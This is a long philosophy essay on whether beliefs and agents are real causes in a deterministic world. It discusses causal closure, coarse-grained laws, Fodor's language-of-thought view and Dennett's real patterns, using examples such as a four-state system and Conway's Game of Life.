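# Are Agents and Beliefs Real Causes in a Deterministic Physical World?

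## What the question means: deterministic systems, levels of description, and beliefs

Mental causation occurs when states of mind, such as beliefs, desires, intentions and pains, cause behaviour. People take it for granted in everyday explanations, as do psychologists and economists. Philosophers have argued about it at least since 1643, when Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how an immaterial soul could move a body when it has no surface to push with. Most philosophers no longer believe in immaterial souls, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes how a version of the problem arises even for someone who thinks that people consist entirely of matter.

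The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* begins with Jennie, who eats a peach because she wants one. Suppose she also believes that there is a peach in the bowl. Her desire and her belief together explain why she reached for the bowl and not the biscuit tin. A physiologist can explain the same movement without mentioning either. Her arm muscles contracted because motor neurons released neurotransmitters onto them, those neurons fired because others had fired, and so on back through her brain to the light that reached her eyes from the bowl.

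Neither explanation looks false. They seem to compete because, in a complete physiological explanation, each step would be sufficient for the next, and wanting a peach would not be listed among the steps. So the wanting is either some of those steps under another description, an additional cause of something that already had sufficient causes, or not a cause at all.

### Determinism and causal closure

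In a deterministic system, the complete state at one time and the laws together fix the state at every later time. List and Pivato (2015) define this formally in *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics*. A history assigns a state to each moment, and the laws permit only some histories. The system is deterministic if every permitted history, cut off at any moment, has exactly one permitted continuation. In such a system, whatever is still possible at a given moment is therefore already necessary. The solar system as Newton described it is deterministic, but a decaying uranium atom is not, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics.

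Determinism is different from predictability, since a system can follow strict laws that no one inside it could ever use to forecast it. It is also different from fate. A fated event happens whatever anyone does, whereas a determined event happens because of what went before, which may include what people did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer because the game is on and he feels a bit thirsty. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entail that he goes. But they do so only by entailing the whole physical state of affairs at the later time, including the state of Ted's brain. This doesn't show that his thirst had no effect, just as each domino in a row still knocks over the next even though the row is about as deterministic as everyday objects get.

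The threat to beliefs comes from a different thesis, causal closure, which says that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. (Both encyclopedias call this "completeness" and mostly keep "closure" for the stronger claim that physical events have only physical causes.) Closure does not need determinism. If the basic laws turn out to be probabilistic, closure can be restated as the claim that physical antecedents fix the probability of every physical event, and the same problem arises for Jennie's want. This matters because people disagree about whether the world is deterministic. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) denies that it is, and treats the orderly behaviour of large objects as an "emergent determinism" that appears when low-level fluctuations average out.

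Two considerations support closure, though neither proves it. Conservation laws seem to leave no room for energy arriving from outside physics, though C. D. Broad suggested in 1925 that a mind might redistribute the brain's energy without changing its quantity. Physicists and physiologists have also found causes for a great many previously unexplained effects, and have not yet needed to posit a separate mental force. A few philosophers still reject closure, some because they trust ordinary explanations by reasons more than they trust closure. Most of the current debate is among people who accept it.

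### When a coarse description has a law of its own

"She wants a peach" is a much coarser description than a list of what every neuron is doing. A microstate is a complete description of a system at the finest level under consideration. A macrostate is a coarser description that many microstates share, and a coarse-graining is the rule that assigns each microstate to a macrostate, discarding detail. The effect of a coarse-graining on the laws is easiest to see in a system small enough to write out in full.

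A simple example of a deterministic system has four microstates, numbered 0 to 3. It goes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. If it is in 3, it stays there. The table shows the system under two groupings of its microstates.

| Microstate now | Microstate next | Grouped as A = {0,1,2}, B = {3} | Grouped as C = {0,3}, D = {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A to A | C to D |
| 1 | 2 | A to A | D to D |
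| 2 | 0 | A to A | D to C |
| 3 | 3 | B to B | C to C |

With A and B, someone who knows only the macrostate can always predict the next one, because A leads to A and B leads to B. The coarse description has its own law, which can be applied without knowing which of 0, 1 and 2 the system is in. C and D follow no such law, since each sometimes leads to C and sometimes to D. An observer who saw only C and D, and who gave the four microstates equal weight, would put the chance of a change at one half every time, so the system would look random to her even though it is deterministic.

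The general condition is that two microstates in the same macrostate must always lead to the same next macrostate. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, says that the two levels "mesh" when this holds. Running the microstate forward and then coarse-graining it gives the same result as coarse-graining first and then applying the macro-law. Of the fifteen ways to group four states, only three meet the condition in this system: the grouping into A and B, the one that keeps every state separate, and the one that puts all four together.

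Trying to repair C and D also produces those last two. Butterfield considers merging the macrostates that cause the trouble, and warns that the result may be uninformative. Here merging leaves a single macrostate containing everything, the least informative result possible. He also considers splitting each macrostate according to where its members go next, which in general need not yield a law either. Here it does, but only by restoring the original four microstates, so the description is no simpler. A coarse description that leaves out detail and still has a law is fairly special.

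The randomness of C and D depends on how much the observer remembers. If she has just seen C followed by C, the system must be in 3 and will stay there. If she has seen C followed by D, it must be in 1, and D comes next. Two successive observations are always enough to predict what follows. *What Is a Macrostate?* treats this dependence on the past as the normal case. At the fine level, the present state may contain all the information from the past that is useful for prediction, but coarse-graining does not generally preserve that property. When it is lost, the coarse observer has to look at past states as well as the present one.

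Knowing a system's past does not always help predict what it will do next. For example, we can start with a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly double it and drop the whole-number part, recording each time only whether the number is below one half. The record gives the binary digits of the starting number in order. Since either digit can follow any string of digits, no record, however long, determines the next entry, even though the rule is deterministic. Whether this is real chance or only ignorance of the microstate is disputed. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, argue that it can be objective chance at the higher level, even though there is none at the level below.

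In physics, macro-laws sometimes mesh with the low-level dynamics and sometimes don't. The equations for diffusion and fluid flow mesh with the motion of molecules, if we allow the meshing to fail after some length of time or for a small class of unusual microstates. *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) describes an even weaker relation, in which the higher-level law need only match the low-level behaviour across part of the range of microstates. Butterfield's example of meshing failing is the pilot-wave theory, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which particles have definite positions and move deterministically. A description of such a world that included only its quantum state, and not the positions, would be indeterministic, with exactly the textbook probabilities, which Butterfield does not find worrying.

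### Beliefs as coarse descriptions

A belief is an intentional state, which in philosophy means a state that is about something. (The term doesn't specifically refer to acting on purpose, though intentions are intentional states too.) Jennie's belief is about the bowl, and it can be wrong. If beliefs are coarse descriptions of physical systems, two relations connect them to the physics.

Supervenience holds when there can be no difference at the higher level without a difference at the lower. For example, a portrait from a dot-matrix printer supervenes on its dots, because the picture cannot change unless the dots do. In the four-state system, any grouping supervenes on the microstates, because the microstate always determines the macrostate. This is true of C and D as well as A and B. So the claim that beliefs supervene on brains does not by itself show that there are any laws about beliefs.

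The other relation is multiple realisation, where different lower-level states make up the same higher-level state on different occasions. A padlock and a combination lock can both be locked, though by different mechanisms. A human and a shark can both be hungry for fish, though quite different neurons are at work. It also happens within one person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jennie, who believes from the age of three that a breakfast cereal is yummy and keeps that belief through years of small changes in her neurons. This is rather like the four-state system staying in A as it moves from 0 to 1 to 2.

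Does the ordinary vocabulary of belief and desire group brain states in the manner of A and B, or of C and D? Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended psychology as a science with its own laws, gave an example of such a law. If someone wants a thing, believes she can get it by a certain act, and judges that act best all things considered, then she forms the intention and acts, other things being equal. By adding "other things being equal", Fodor concedes that the meshing is not exact. Two people may share the want, the belief and the judgement, but one of them may have a stroke on the way to the bowl. David Papineau makes a more basic complaint, which Butterfield endorses, that Fodor assumed physical laws would mesh with psychological categories and gave no reason why they should. Papineau suggests that selection often supplies the reason. When a process keeps the arrangements that produce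 a given result and weeds out the others, it is no accident that physically different arrangements lead to the same result. This seems a promising idea about beliefs, but how widely it applies is an empirical question that the four-state example cannot settle.

### Three questions, and two meanings of "independent"

Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether beliefs exist, whether they cause anything, and whether the physical facts determine which beliefs a system has. Descartes answered yes to the first two and no to the third. Epiphenomenalists hold that physical events produce mental states but mental states produce nothing, so they answer yes to the first and no to the second. Physicalists hold that everything depends on and is determined by the physical, so they answer yes to the third. That leaves the second open, just as we can accept that the dots in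 a portrait determine what it depicts and still ask whether the portrait made a visitor smile.

The Eleatic principle holds that to exist is to have causal powers. For anyone who accepts it, existence and causation are hard to separate, and a belief that causes nothing may not exist. The principle is optional, though, and it is better to argue for it than to assume it.

An event can have a meaning and cause something without the meaning contributing to the effect. When a soprano sings a word on a high note and a glass shatters, the pitch and loudness of the sound break the glass, and the word's meaning plays no part. Hardly anyone in the present debate denies that the event in Jennie's head that is her belief helped to move her arm. The dispute is over whether it did so because it was a belief about a peach, or only through its electrical and chemical properties.

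People who doubt that beliefs are causes often say that beliefs are not *independent* causes, but "independent" has two meanings. One is that the belief could vary while the physics stayed the same. Physicalists deny this because supervenience rules it out. For example, the four-state system cannot move from A to B while its microstate stays at 1. Elliott Sober and Lawrence Shapiro, whom Butterfield follows here, think it is incoherent to ask what would happen if one changed a belief and held its physical basis fixed, since that basis is already sufficient for the belief.

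"Independent" can also mean that the physical cause does not make the belief redundant. When a dropped match and a bolt of lightning set fire to a house at the same moment, two separate processes cause one effect, and either would have been enough. Jennie's want and her neurons are different, because the want depends on the neurons. One can take this dependence to show that the want does not compete with the physical cause, so both can be causes of what she does. Or one can conclude, as Jaegwon Kim does, that a cause which gets all its causal power from its physical basis contributes nothing of its own. Denying that beliefs are independent in the first sense does not settle whether they are independent in the second, and the step from one to the other is the only one physicalists disagree about.

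Four positions dominate the debate. Fodor and others hold that beliefs are physical structures in the head that cause behaviour because of how they are built and what they stand for. Daniel Dennett holds that having beliefs means behaving in a certain real pattern, which an observer can use to predict the system with a far shorter description than its physics would require. Kim holds that physical causes alone produce behaviour, so a belief either is one of those causes or causes nothing. Christian List and Peter Menzies hold that the belief, rather than its exact neural basis, is often the cause of an action, because the action would still have occurred if different neurons had realised the same belief, but not if the belief had been absent.

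## The view that beliefs are inner structures that cause behaviour

Fodor holds that when Jennie believes there is a peach in the bowl, her brain contains a symbol that means there is a peach in the bowl, and uses it as a premise in working out what is true and what to do. If she only hoped there was one, her brain would contain the same symbol but use it differently. Fodor calls believing and hoping computational relations to the symbol, because they consist in what her brain does with it.

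The symbol is a physical state made of parts, as a written sentence is made of words. One part stands for the peach and another for the bowl. Fodor called the system of symbols the language of thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to a computer's machine language or the formal languages of logic. It is distinct from the languages people speak, so an infant or a baboon could have one.

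### How form can track meaning

The meaning of the soprano's word played no part in breaking the glass. The meaning of a brain state likewise seems to have no effect, because neurons respond to voltages and chemicals, not to what those are about.

Fodor's solution comes from logic and the theory of computation. Suppose someone thinks that there is no coffee at home, and that if there is no coffee at home she should stop at the shop. She concludes that she should stop at the shop. We can write the first thought as P and the second as IF P THEN Q. A mechanism that can only compare shapes can find a string that starts with IF, check whether the part between IF and THEN matches another stored string, and if so copy out the part after THEN. The mechanism needs no information about coffee, but whenever P and IF P THEN Q are both true, the string it writes is also true, whatever P and Q mean.

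A brain with many mechanisms like this would tend to go from true beliefs to other true beliefs, and from wants to acts that satisfy them. Each step would happen because of the symbols' form, but it would also make sense given what the symbols mean, because the rules for manipulating the forms fit the meanings. So Fodor can say that Jennie reached for the bowl because of what she believed, without adding any force to the ones physiologists study.

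### Arguments for inner sentences

Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987) begins with how well everyday psychology works. A stranger phones from another state to invite Fodor to lecture, Fodor says which flight he will be on, and days later the stranger finds him at the airport. Anyone can predict this by assuming that Fodor wants to give the lecture and believes the flight will get him there, though no one could have predicted it from the physics of his body. Fodor thinks the best explanation of this success is that people really do have states with those contents, which interact roughly as everyday psychology describes. The success is some evidence for his view, but a theory can predict well and still be wrong about the underlying structure, like Ptolemaic astronomy, which predicted eclipses despite placing the Earth at the centre.

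The argument from productivity starts from the fact that people can think indefinitely many new thoughts with a finite stock of concepts. The Open Encyclopedia's example is the question of how many kilograms of fresh citrus are shipped to Antarctic research stations each year, which few readers will have considered before. Rules for combining reusable parts would explain this ability. But no one ever has infinitely many thoughts, so the argument relies on what people could think with unlimited time and memory, and a critic can deny that their thoughts would be unlimited even then.

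The argument from systematicity doesn't depend on our being able to think infinitely many thoughts. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise. We would expect these abilities to go together if thoughts have parts that can change places, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were a single unstructured state. This seems to me the better argument, though it supports a weaker claim than that thoughts are structured like sentences. A map also has parts that can change places, and anyone who can draw the church north of the pub can draw the pub north of the church.

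### Why psychology need not reduce to physics

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that most special sciences, meaning sciences other than basic physics, have laws that physics cannot replace. On his view, laws about inner symbols, if such symbols exist, are not just abbreviated statements of physics.

Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, describes the simple kind of reduction that Fodor used as a contrast. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists identify baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, the sour taste with hydrogen ions and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide, and can then derive the cooks' law. In general, a law that S1 brings about S2 reduces to physics if "bridge laws" connect S1 to a physical kind P1 and S2 to a physical kind P2, and it is a law of physics that P1 brings about P2.

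Fodor's counterexample is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, because people spend the debased coins and keep the others. The law is about monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be an enormous list joined by "or". The list would also have to include every currency that people could use, since a law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. Fodor thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if physics had a single kind that matched monetary exchange.

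A reductionist might accept the list and call it a law anyway. Fodor replies that it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat, but not a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. He admits that someone could disagree, but says they would then need a new account of what makes something a scientific kind.

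He expects psychology to be like economics. If different neural states can realise the same belief, each instance of the belief is a neural event, but the kind "believes there is a peach in the bowl" matches no neural kind. This is consistent with causal closure and explains why psychological laws have exceptions, such as the stroke on the way to the bowl. Most of the neural states that realise Jennie's want, belief and judgement lead by physical law to a state that realises reaching, but a few do not, and in those cases the psychological law fails without any physical law being broken.

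Papineau's complaint that Fodor gave no reason why such different physical states should lead to the same result still needs an answer. Fodor suggested that neuroscientists might explain, for each kind of neural state, why it has the behavioural effects it does. But a separate explanation for each case would not tell us why the cases agree. Selection may be part of the answer, as Papineau suggests. Loewer (2009) takes the title of *Why is there anything except physics?* from a question Fodor asked when defending his view against Kim. Fodor's 1974 argument is about which laws there are, not what beliefs are made of, so it doesn't require sentences in the head, and Dennett could accept all of it.

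### The chess program that gets its queen out early

In "A Cure for the Common Code?", Dennett recalls a chess programmer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But no part of the program meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency came from all the parts working together. If we can correctly attribute that belief to the program without finding a matching symbol inside it, perhaps we can do the same with Jennie.

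Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, discusses another of Dennett's examples, in which Mary is a person and Ruth and Sally are robots. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's. Sally produces the same actions by a different method of computation, so her delays and errors may differ. Someone who attributes Mary's beliefs to the robots will predict Sally's actions as well as Ruth's. Dennett concludes that someone who attributes beliefs to a system is not committed to any view of how it works inside.

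Fodor replied that a system's rules don't have to be written down inside it, but the information it applies them to does have to be. The chess program contains explicit representations of the board and of possible moves. Its tendency to move its queen early belongs to its rules, so it doesn't have to be written down. Lewis Carroll's 1895 argument is a good reason to accept this distinction. If a reasoner had to consult a written rule before every inference, it would need another rule for applying the first, and so on forever.

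I think this reply works, but it means that Fodor's view covers fewer beliefs than we ordinarily attribute to people. Jennie presumably believes that peaches are smaller than houses, though she may never have thought about it. Fodor has to treat this as something she would readily infer, not as a symbol that has been causing things. Her belief about the peach in the bowl is still a good candidate for a symbol of that kind.

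### Networks with no separate beliefs

Suppose Jennie believes that her keys are in the bowl and that a peach is in it too. She wants both, but today she goes to the bowl only because of her belief about the peach. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that in everyday psychology we treat this as possible, and so assume that each belief is a separate state that can cause an action without the others contributing.

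They then trained a small artificial neural network to judge sixteen propositions, such as that dogs have fur, as true or false. A network like this stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its units. They trained a second network on the same propositions and one more, and its connection strengths differed from the first network's throughout. No group of connections held the extra proposition. Since every connection helps to store many propositions, they saw no sense in asking which stored proposition had caused a given answer. They concluded that if human memory works this way, there are no beliefs of the kind that everyday psychology describes. (Paul Churchland reaches a similar conclusion on broader grounds.)

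One reply is that a belief could be stored across all of a network's connections and still be a separate cause when active. A network has one pattern of activity when it processes "dogs have fur" and another when it processes "cats have paws", and these patterns could be the causes of behaviour. Ramsey, Stich and Garon answered that beliefs last for years, while patterns of activity come and go. That's true, but to say which belief made Jennie go to the bowl, Fodor only needs the active state to be discrete.

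Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had already replied differently in 1988, arguing that a neural network might be the hardware on which a language of thought runs. Similarly, someone who examined a computer's individual transistors wouldn't find the sentences in a document stored on it. So the network experiment shows that a system can store information without separable parts for each proposition, but it doesn't show that brains do so, or that a system with tangled connections can't have separable states at a higher level.

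### Content depends on surroundings, but causes are local

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which its inhabitants call "water", has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Suppose a person on Earth, before anyone knew chemistry, has a duplicate on Twin Earth whose brain is in the same state, ignoring the water in it. The person on Earth has beliefs about H2O and the duplicate has beliefs about XYZ, so what a belief is about depends partly on things outside the head. But when the two reach for a glass, the same neural steps move their arms, and the difference in what their beliefs are about seems to have no effect.

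In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor replied that the twins also share a "narrow" content. He defined it as a function from surroundings to ordinary content, so the same inner state is about H2O if its owner lives on Earth and about XYZ if they live on Twin Earth. Narrow content depends only on what is in the head, so it can play a part in local causation. But it isn't about anything until we specify the surroundings, and it is hard to put into words, since our words have ordinary content. Fodor later gave it up and argued that psychologists could safely ignore cases like Twin Earth.

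Fred Dretske kept ordinary content and proposed a different causal role for it in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). When a room gets cold, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and the furnace comes on. The cold is the triggering cause. The bending strip turns on the furnace and not the lights because an electrician wired it that way, and Dretske calls the electrician's work a structuring cause. He thinks learning does for animals what the electrician does for the thermostat. A state in Jennie's brain reliably indicated peaches. When that state led her to reach, she got peaches, and this strengthened its connection to reaching. So what the state indicated helps explain why it now moves her arm.

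A property can play this role even if nothing in the mechanism responds to it. A vending machine responds only to a coin's size and weight, but engineers built it that way because of what such coins are worth. On Dretske's account, however, the content had its effect in the past. The neural state still triggers today's reaching, and a critic can say that today's content adds nothing. The account also fits learned recognition better than new thoughts. If Jennie visits a friend and believes for the first time that there is a peach in the blue vase, that belief has no history of reward. An inner sentence might help here, since each of its parts could have a history even if the combination is new.

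### The modern defence

Fodor and his allies often argued that the language of thought was the only serious theory available. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, give up that claim. They accept that minds also use images, maps and associations, and argue that inner sentences best explain a wide range of experiments. They look for six properties:

- separate parts
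- parts that stay the same when they change roles, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"
- predicates applied to subjects
- logical operators such as NOT and OR
- automatic use in inference
- abstract content

None is strictly required, but they predict that the properties will tend to occur together.

Some of the evidence for this view comes from visual memory. People who have seen a picture of a book may remember its colour but forget whether it was open, or the other way round. They also sometimes attach a feature of one object to another. It is hard to see how a purely picture-like memory would produce these errors, since the part of a picture that shows an object's colour also shows its shape. This is good evidence that visual memories have separable parts, but a memory of how a book looked a moment ago is very different from a belief that explains why someone got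 on a plane.

Other evidence comes from how people learn concepts. Piantadosi and colleagues taught people made-up words, such as "wudsy" for the tallest object that is either blue or green, and compared their learning with that of computer models. Models with no built-in logic matched people poorly. Models with a full set of operators such as AND, OR and NOT matched them better, and adding "all" and "some" improved the match again. But a model can match what people do without sharing their inner workings, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree that it would take further evidence to show that people's brains contain the same structures.

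Experimenters have also looked for logic in animals and young children. In the four-cup task, they hide one reward in each of two pairs of cups and then show that one cup is empty. Someone who can reason "A or B, not A, therefore B" will choose the other cup in that pair. Children aged three and five succeed, but those aged two and a half do not. A grey parrot called Griffin succeeded on nearly every trial of a modified version in which guessing would work a third of the time.

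The evidence closest to everyday belief concerns implicit attitudes, which psychologists measure by how quickly people sort words and pictures. Kurdi and Banaji found that telling people once that a group would appear with pleasant or unpleasant pictures changed their attitudes more than 37 actual pairings did. This counts against the common assumption that implicit attitudes are mere associations. Kurdi and Dunham told people that if they saw a purple pentagon, they could conclude that someone called Ibbonif was malicious. If the shape never appeared, people formed no attitude to Ibbonif, even though they had just read his name next to "malicious". They seem to have responded to the "if", which an association would leave out. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think it unlikely that this structure came from the English the participants were reading, because such processes don't seem to need the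 working memory that silent speech uses.

### Replies to the modern defence

In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) argues that human thinking fits these predictions badly. He says that if our minds ran on logical operators, we should find reasoning by rules much easier than we do. *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023), the three philosophers' response to thirty commentaries, attributes errors in such reasoning to how minds store and update beliefs, not to the format of the beliefs.

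Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, thinks young children in the cup tasks may imagine one possibility at a time without using OR. This would explain why three-year-olds often choose at random between a cup that must contain a reward and one that only might. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues point to a study by Alderete and Xu in which three-year-olds chose correctly about 90% of the time. The study used transparent gumball machines, which put less strain on memory. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues agree the question is still open. The Open Encyclopedia reports a similar disagreement about whether infants have a concept of negation by twelve months or only at around seventeen to nineteen months.

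The most important reply for the question of mental causation is Chalmers's *The computational and the representational language-of-thought hypotheses* (2023). He distinguishes the claim that thoughts are structured representations from Fodor's stronger claim that thinking is computation on symbols. He accepts the weaker claim, rejects the stronger one, and says that the article he is replying to defends only the weaker. If he is right, beliefs may still be structured states that cause behaviour, but we would need another explanation of how their form tracks their meaning, because Fodor's depends on the stronger claim.

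### Changing one belief at a time

If beliefs are inner structures, it should in principle be possible to change one without changing most of the others. Suppose a surgeon could remove Jennie's belief that there is a peach in the bowl. She would still want a peach, know what a bowl is, and go to the bowl for her keys. But all the behaviour that depended on the belief would change together. She would stop reaching for the bowl when she was hungry, stop telling guests that there was fruit, and perhaps put peaches on her shopping list. Beliefs she had inferred from it might survive if she had other reasons for them.

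Dennett's account allows for this but doesn't predict it. On his view, Sally has all of Mary's beliefs even if no part of her could be changed to remove just one. List and Menzies require only that Jennie would have acted differently without the belief, which could be true even if the belief were spread throughout her brain. Fodor's view also implies that there is a fact about whether she went to the bowl because of the peach or the keys, even if she would have gone either way. In the experiments on memory and attitudes, researchers change what people see or read and then infer their inner states. A more direct test would change the inner state itself, as experimenters can sometimes do in animals.

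## The view that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour

Unlike Fodor, who looks for beliefs inside the head, Dennett starts from what people do and asks how an observer could predict it. He thinks there are three ways to predict what a thing will do, and he calls them stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. This works for anything in principle, but it usually takes far too much effort. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its makers, or evolution, shaped it to do. We can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip, though we will be wrong if the clock is broken. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation,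 and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. Anyone who knows that Jennie is hungry and that she has seen the peach can predict that she will reach for the bowl.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, ranks the physical, design and intentional stances in that order when their predictions disagree. The more reliable predictions take much more computing. He holds that a system has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts what it does. Many readers took this to mean that beliefs are convenient fictions, and *Real Patterns* is his answer to them.

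### Centres of gravity and lost socks

Dennett had often compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith said that centres of gravity are useful fictions, because the Earth and the Moon are not really points. Dretske said that centres of gravity are perfectly real.

Dennett replies that a centre of gravity is a mathematical point defined using physical facts, and that we can define as many such points as we like. He defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would hold every sock he has ever lost. It is as precise as the Earth's centre of gravity, but no one can use it to predict anything. Physicists take centres of gravity seriously because these points help to represent real forces simply. So we can leave aside whether abstract objects exist in general, and ask whether beliefs are more like centres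 of gravity or the lost sock centre.

### How much noise a pattern can survive

To show what makes the difference, Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The basic pattern, which he calls "bar code", alternates ten black dots with ten white ones in every row, making five black squares. He then had a computer add a different amount of random noise to most of the frames. In one frame almost every dot still fits the pattern, and in another no one can see the squares.

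Sending someone a frame by giving the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, whatever the frame looks like. Dennett holds that a frame contains a real pattern if some shorter description would let the receiver rebuild it exactly, such as "bar code, except for dots 57, 88, ...". He takes this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that has no description much shorter than itself.

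Dennett doesn't calculate when listing the exceptions saves space. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so the list saves space only if fewer than about 90 dots are wrong, which is 10% noise. In a better code, the sender gives the number of wrong dots and then the frame's position in an agreed list of all the frames with that many wrong dots. If a fraction p of the dots is wrong, this takes about −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits per dot. The table leaves out the small, fixed number of bits needed to describe bar code itself.

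| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits to list each wrong dot | Bits with an ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than sending every dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". In two of his frames, a quarter of the dots depart from the bar code pattern. He says that one real pattern in such a frame is bar code with a list of exceptions, but that list would take two and a half times as many bits as the 900 needed to send every dot. This description therefore fails his test, though bar code still passes because the ideal code needs only 730 bits.

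The saving is not large, though, and it shrinks quickly as the noise increases. At 40% noise it is about 26 bits, and describing bar code would probably use those up. In a frame a hundred times larger, with the same squares and the same noise, the saving would be about 2,600 bits, and describing bar code would take hardly any more bits than before. By this test, whether a pattern is there depends on how much data we have as well as how noisy it is. That seems right for beliefs too. One reach towards a bowl fits many different wants, but after years of watching Jennie shop and eat we would have little doubt that she likes peaches.

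At 50% noise the ideal code saves nothing, and Dennett concludes that it makes no sense to speak of an "indiscernible pattern" in the frame, even though the same program printed it. One of his footnotes almost raises a complication, which is that a computer's random numbers come from a short rule. Someone who knew the program and its starting number could rebuild the frame, and for a large enough frame, sending those two things would take far fewer bits than sending every dot. So a pattern can pass the compression test even if no one could ever see it, although Dennett also says that a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise. The same conflict arises in any deterministic world, because whatever looks like noise in a person's behaviour also follows from the laws and an earlier state.

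### Simple bets and accurate bets

We often want to predict data, not just copy it. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that it will often be wrong. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his predictions take much longer to work out. Brown says that his pattern is the real one, and Jones replies that his own bets are making him rich too.

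Suppose Jones is right three times in four, and both make even bets of one pound. Jones gains 50p per bet on average and Brown gains 90p. If Jones can place two bets while Brown is calculating one, Jones earns more. Neither is under an illusion, since someone who bet on a pattern that wasn't there would gain nothing in the long run.

Animals make the same trade-off. An insect-eating bird tracks individual insects, but an anteater licks up whatever is in an area full of ants. Scientists also make it when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. *Computational Mechanics*, a technical work on pattern and prediction, credits Dennett's account as the first to make error-tolerant predictors central to an explicit theory of what patterns are.

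### A chess player in a deterministic world

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a deterministic world simple enough to describe in full. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off. At each tick, every cell follows the same rule, based on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick. Otherwise it will be off.

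Cells in this world only switch on and off, so nothing moves. But one arrangement of five cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal after four ticks. Players soon talk about gliders as moving objects. They also talk about "eaters", which can destroy a glider in four ticks and then return to their original shape. If nothing gets in a glider's way, a player can predict where it will be in 400 ticks without applying the rule to any cell. In the terms used for the four-state system, the glider law meshes with the cell rule until debris arrives.

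With enough gliders and eaters, someone could in principle build a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-copying version would take about ten trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Such a machine could run a chess program and play against itself.

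Dennett compares three ways of predicting what a chess-playing machine built in the Game of Life will do. From the physical stance, an observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, applying the rule about a billion billion times. From the design stance, she could ignore the cells and follow the machine's symbols and states. From the intentional stance, she could look at the position on the board, find White's best move, and predict that the machine will make it. Once she knows which streams of gliders stand for which moves, she can also predict which stream will appear next.

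She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. Her prediction leaves out almost everything about the cells, but it very briefly describes the part of the future she cares about. Although this world contains only cells following one rule, an observer who never noticed the chess would miss a regularity that is there. Dennett thinks people are like this. You can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, but it would be hopeless to try to predict it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles.

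### Order without an orderly process

Fodor could accept all of this and say that the intentional stance works on people because their brains contain sentences. On his view, the pattern is clean inside the head, and accidents blur it before it appears in behaviour, just as Dennett's program printed perfect squares and then spoiled them.

Dennett answers with three more frames, which he made in the opposite way. He scattered black dots so that they were thickest around five evenly spaced lines and thinned out gradually on either side. Then he repeatedly dropped a slit three dots high onto the frame at random and turned all three dots the colour of the majority. Sharper edges slowly appeared, and the frames came to look much like noisy bar code, although the process never involved a clean set of squares. Someone who looked closely could tell the two kinds of frame apart, because edges in the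 second kind are more often a dot or so out of place, but it could still be sensible to describe both as bar code.

He suggests that beliefs get their sharp boundaries from language. Jennie's brain state may vary by degree in many ways at once, but when she says "there's a peach in the bowl" she has to choose a particular sentence. The underlying order, he thinks, comes from evolution and learning, which tend to produce systems that follow good rules whether or not anything in them represents the rules. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, but no one expects to find those principles represented in the bird. This explanation is close to Papineau's suggestion about why physically different brains behave alike.

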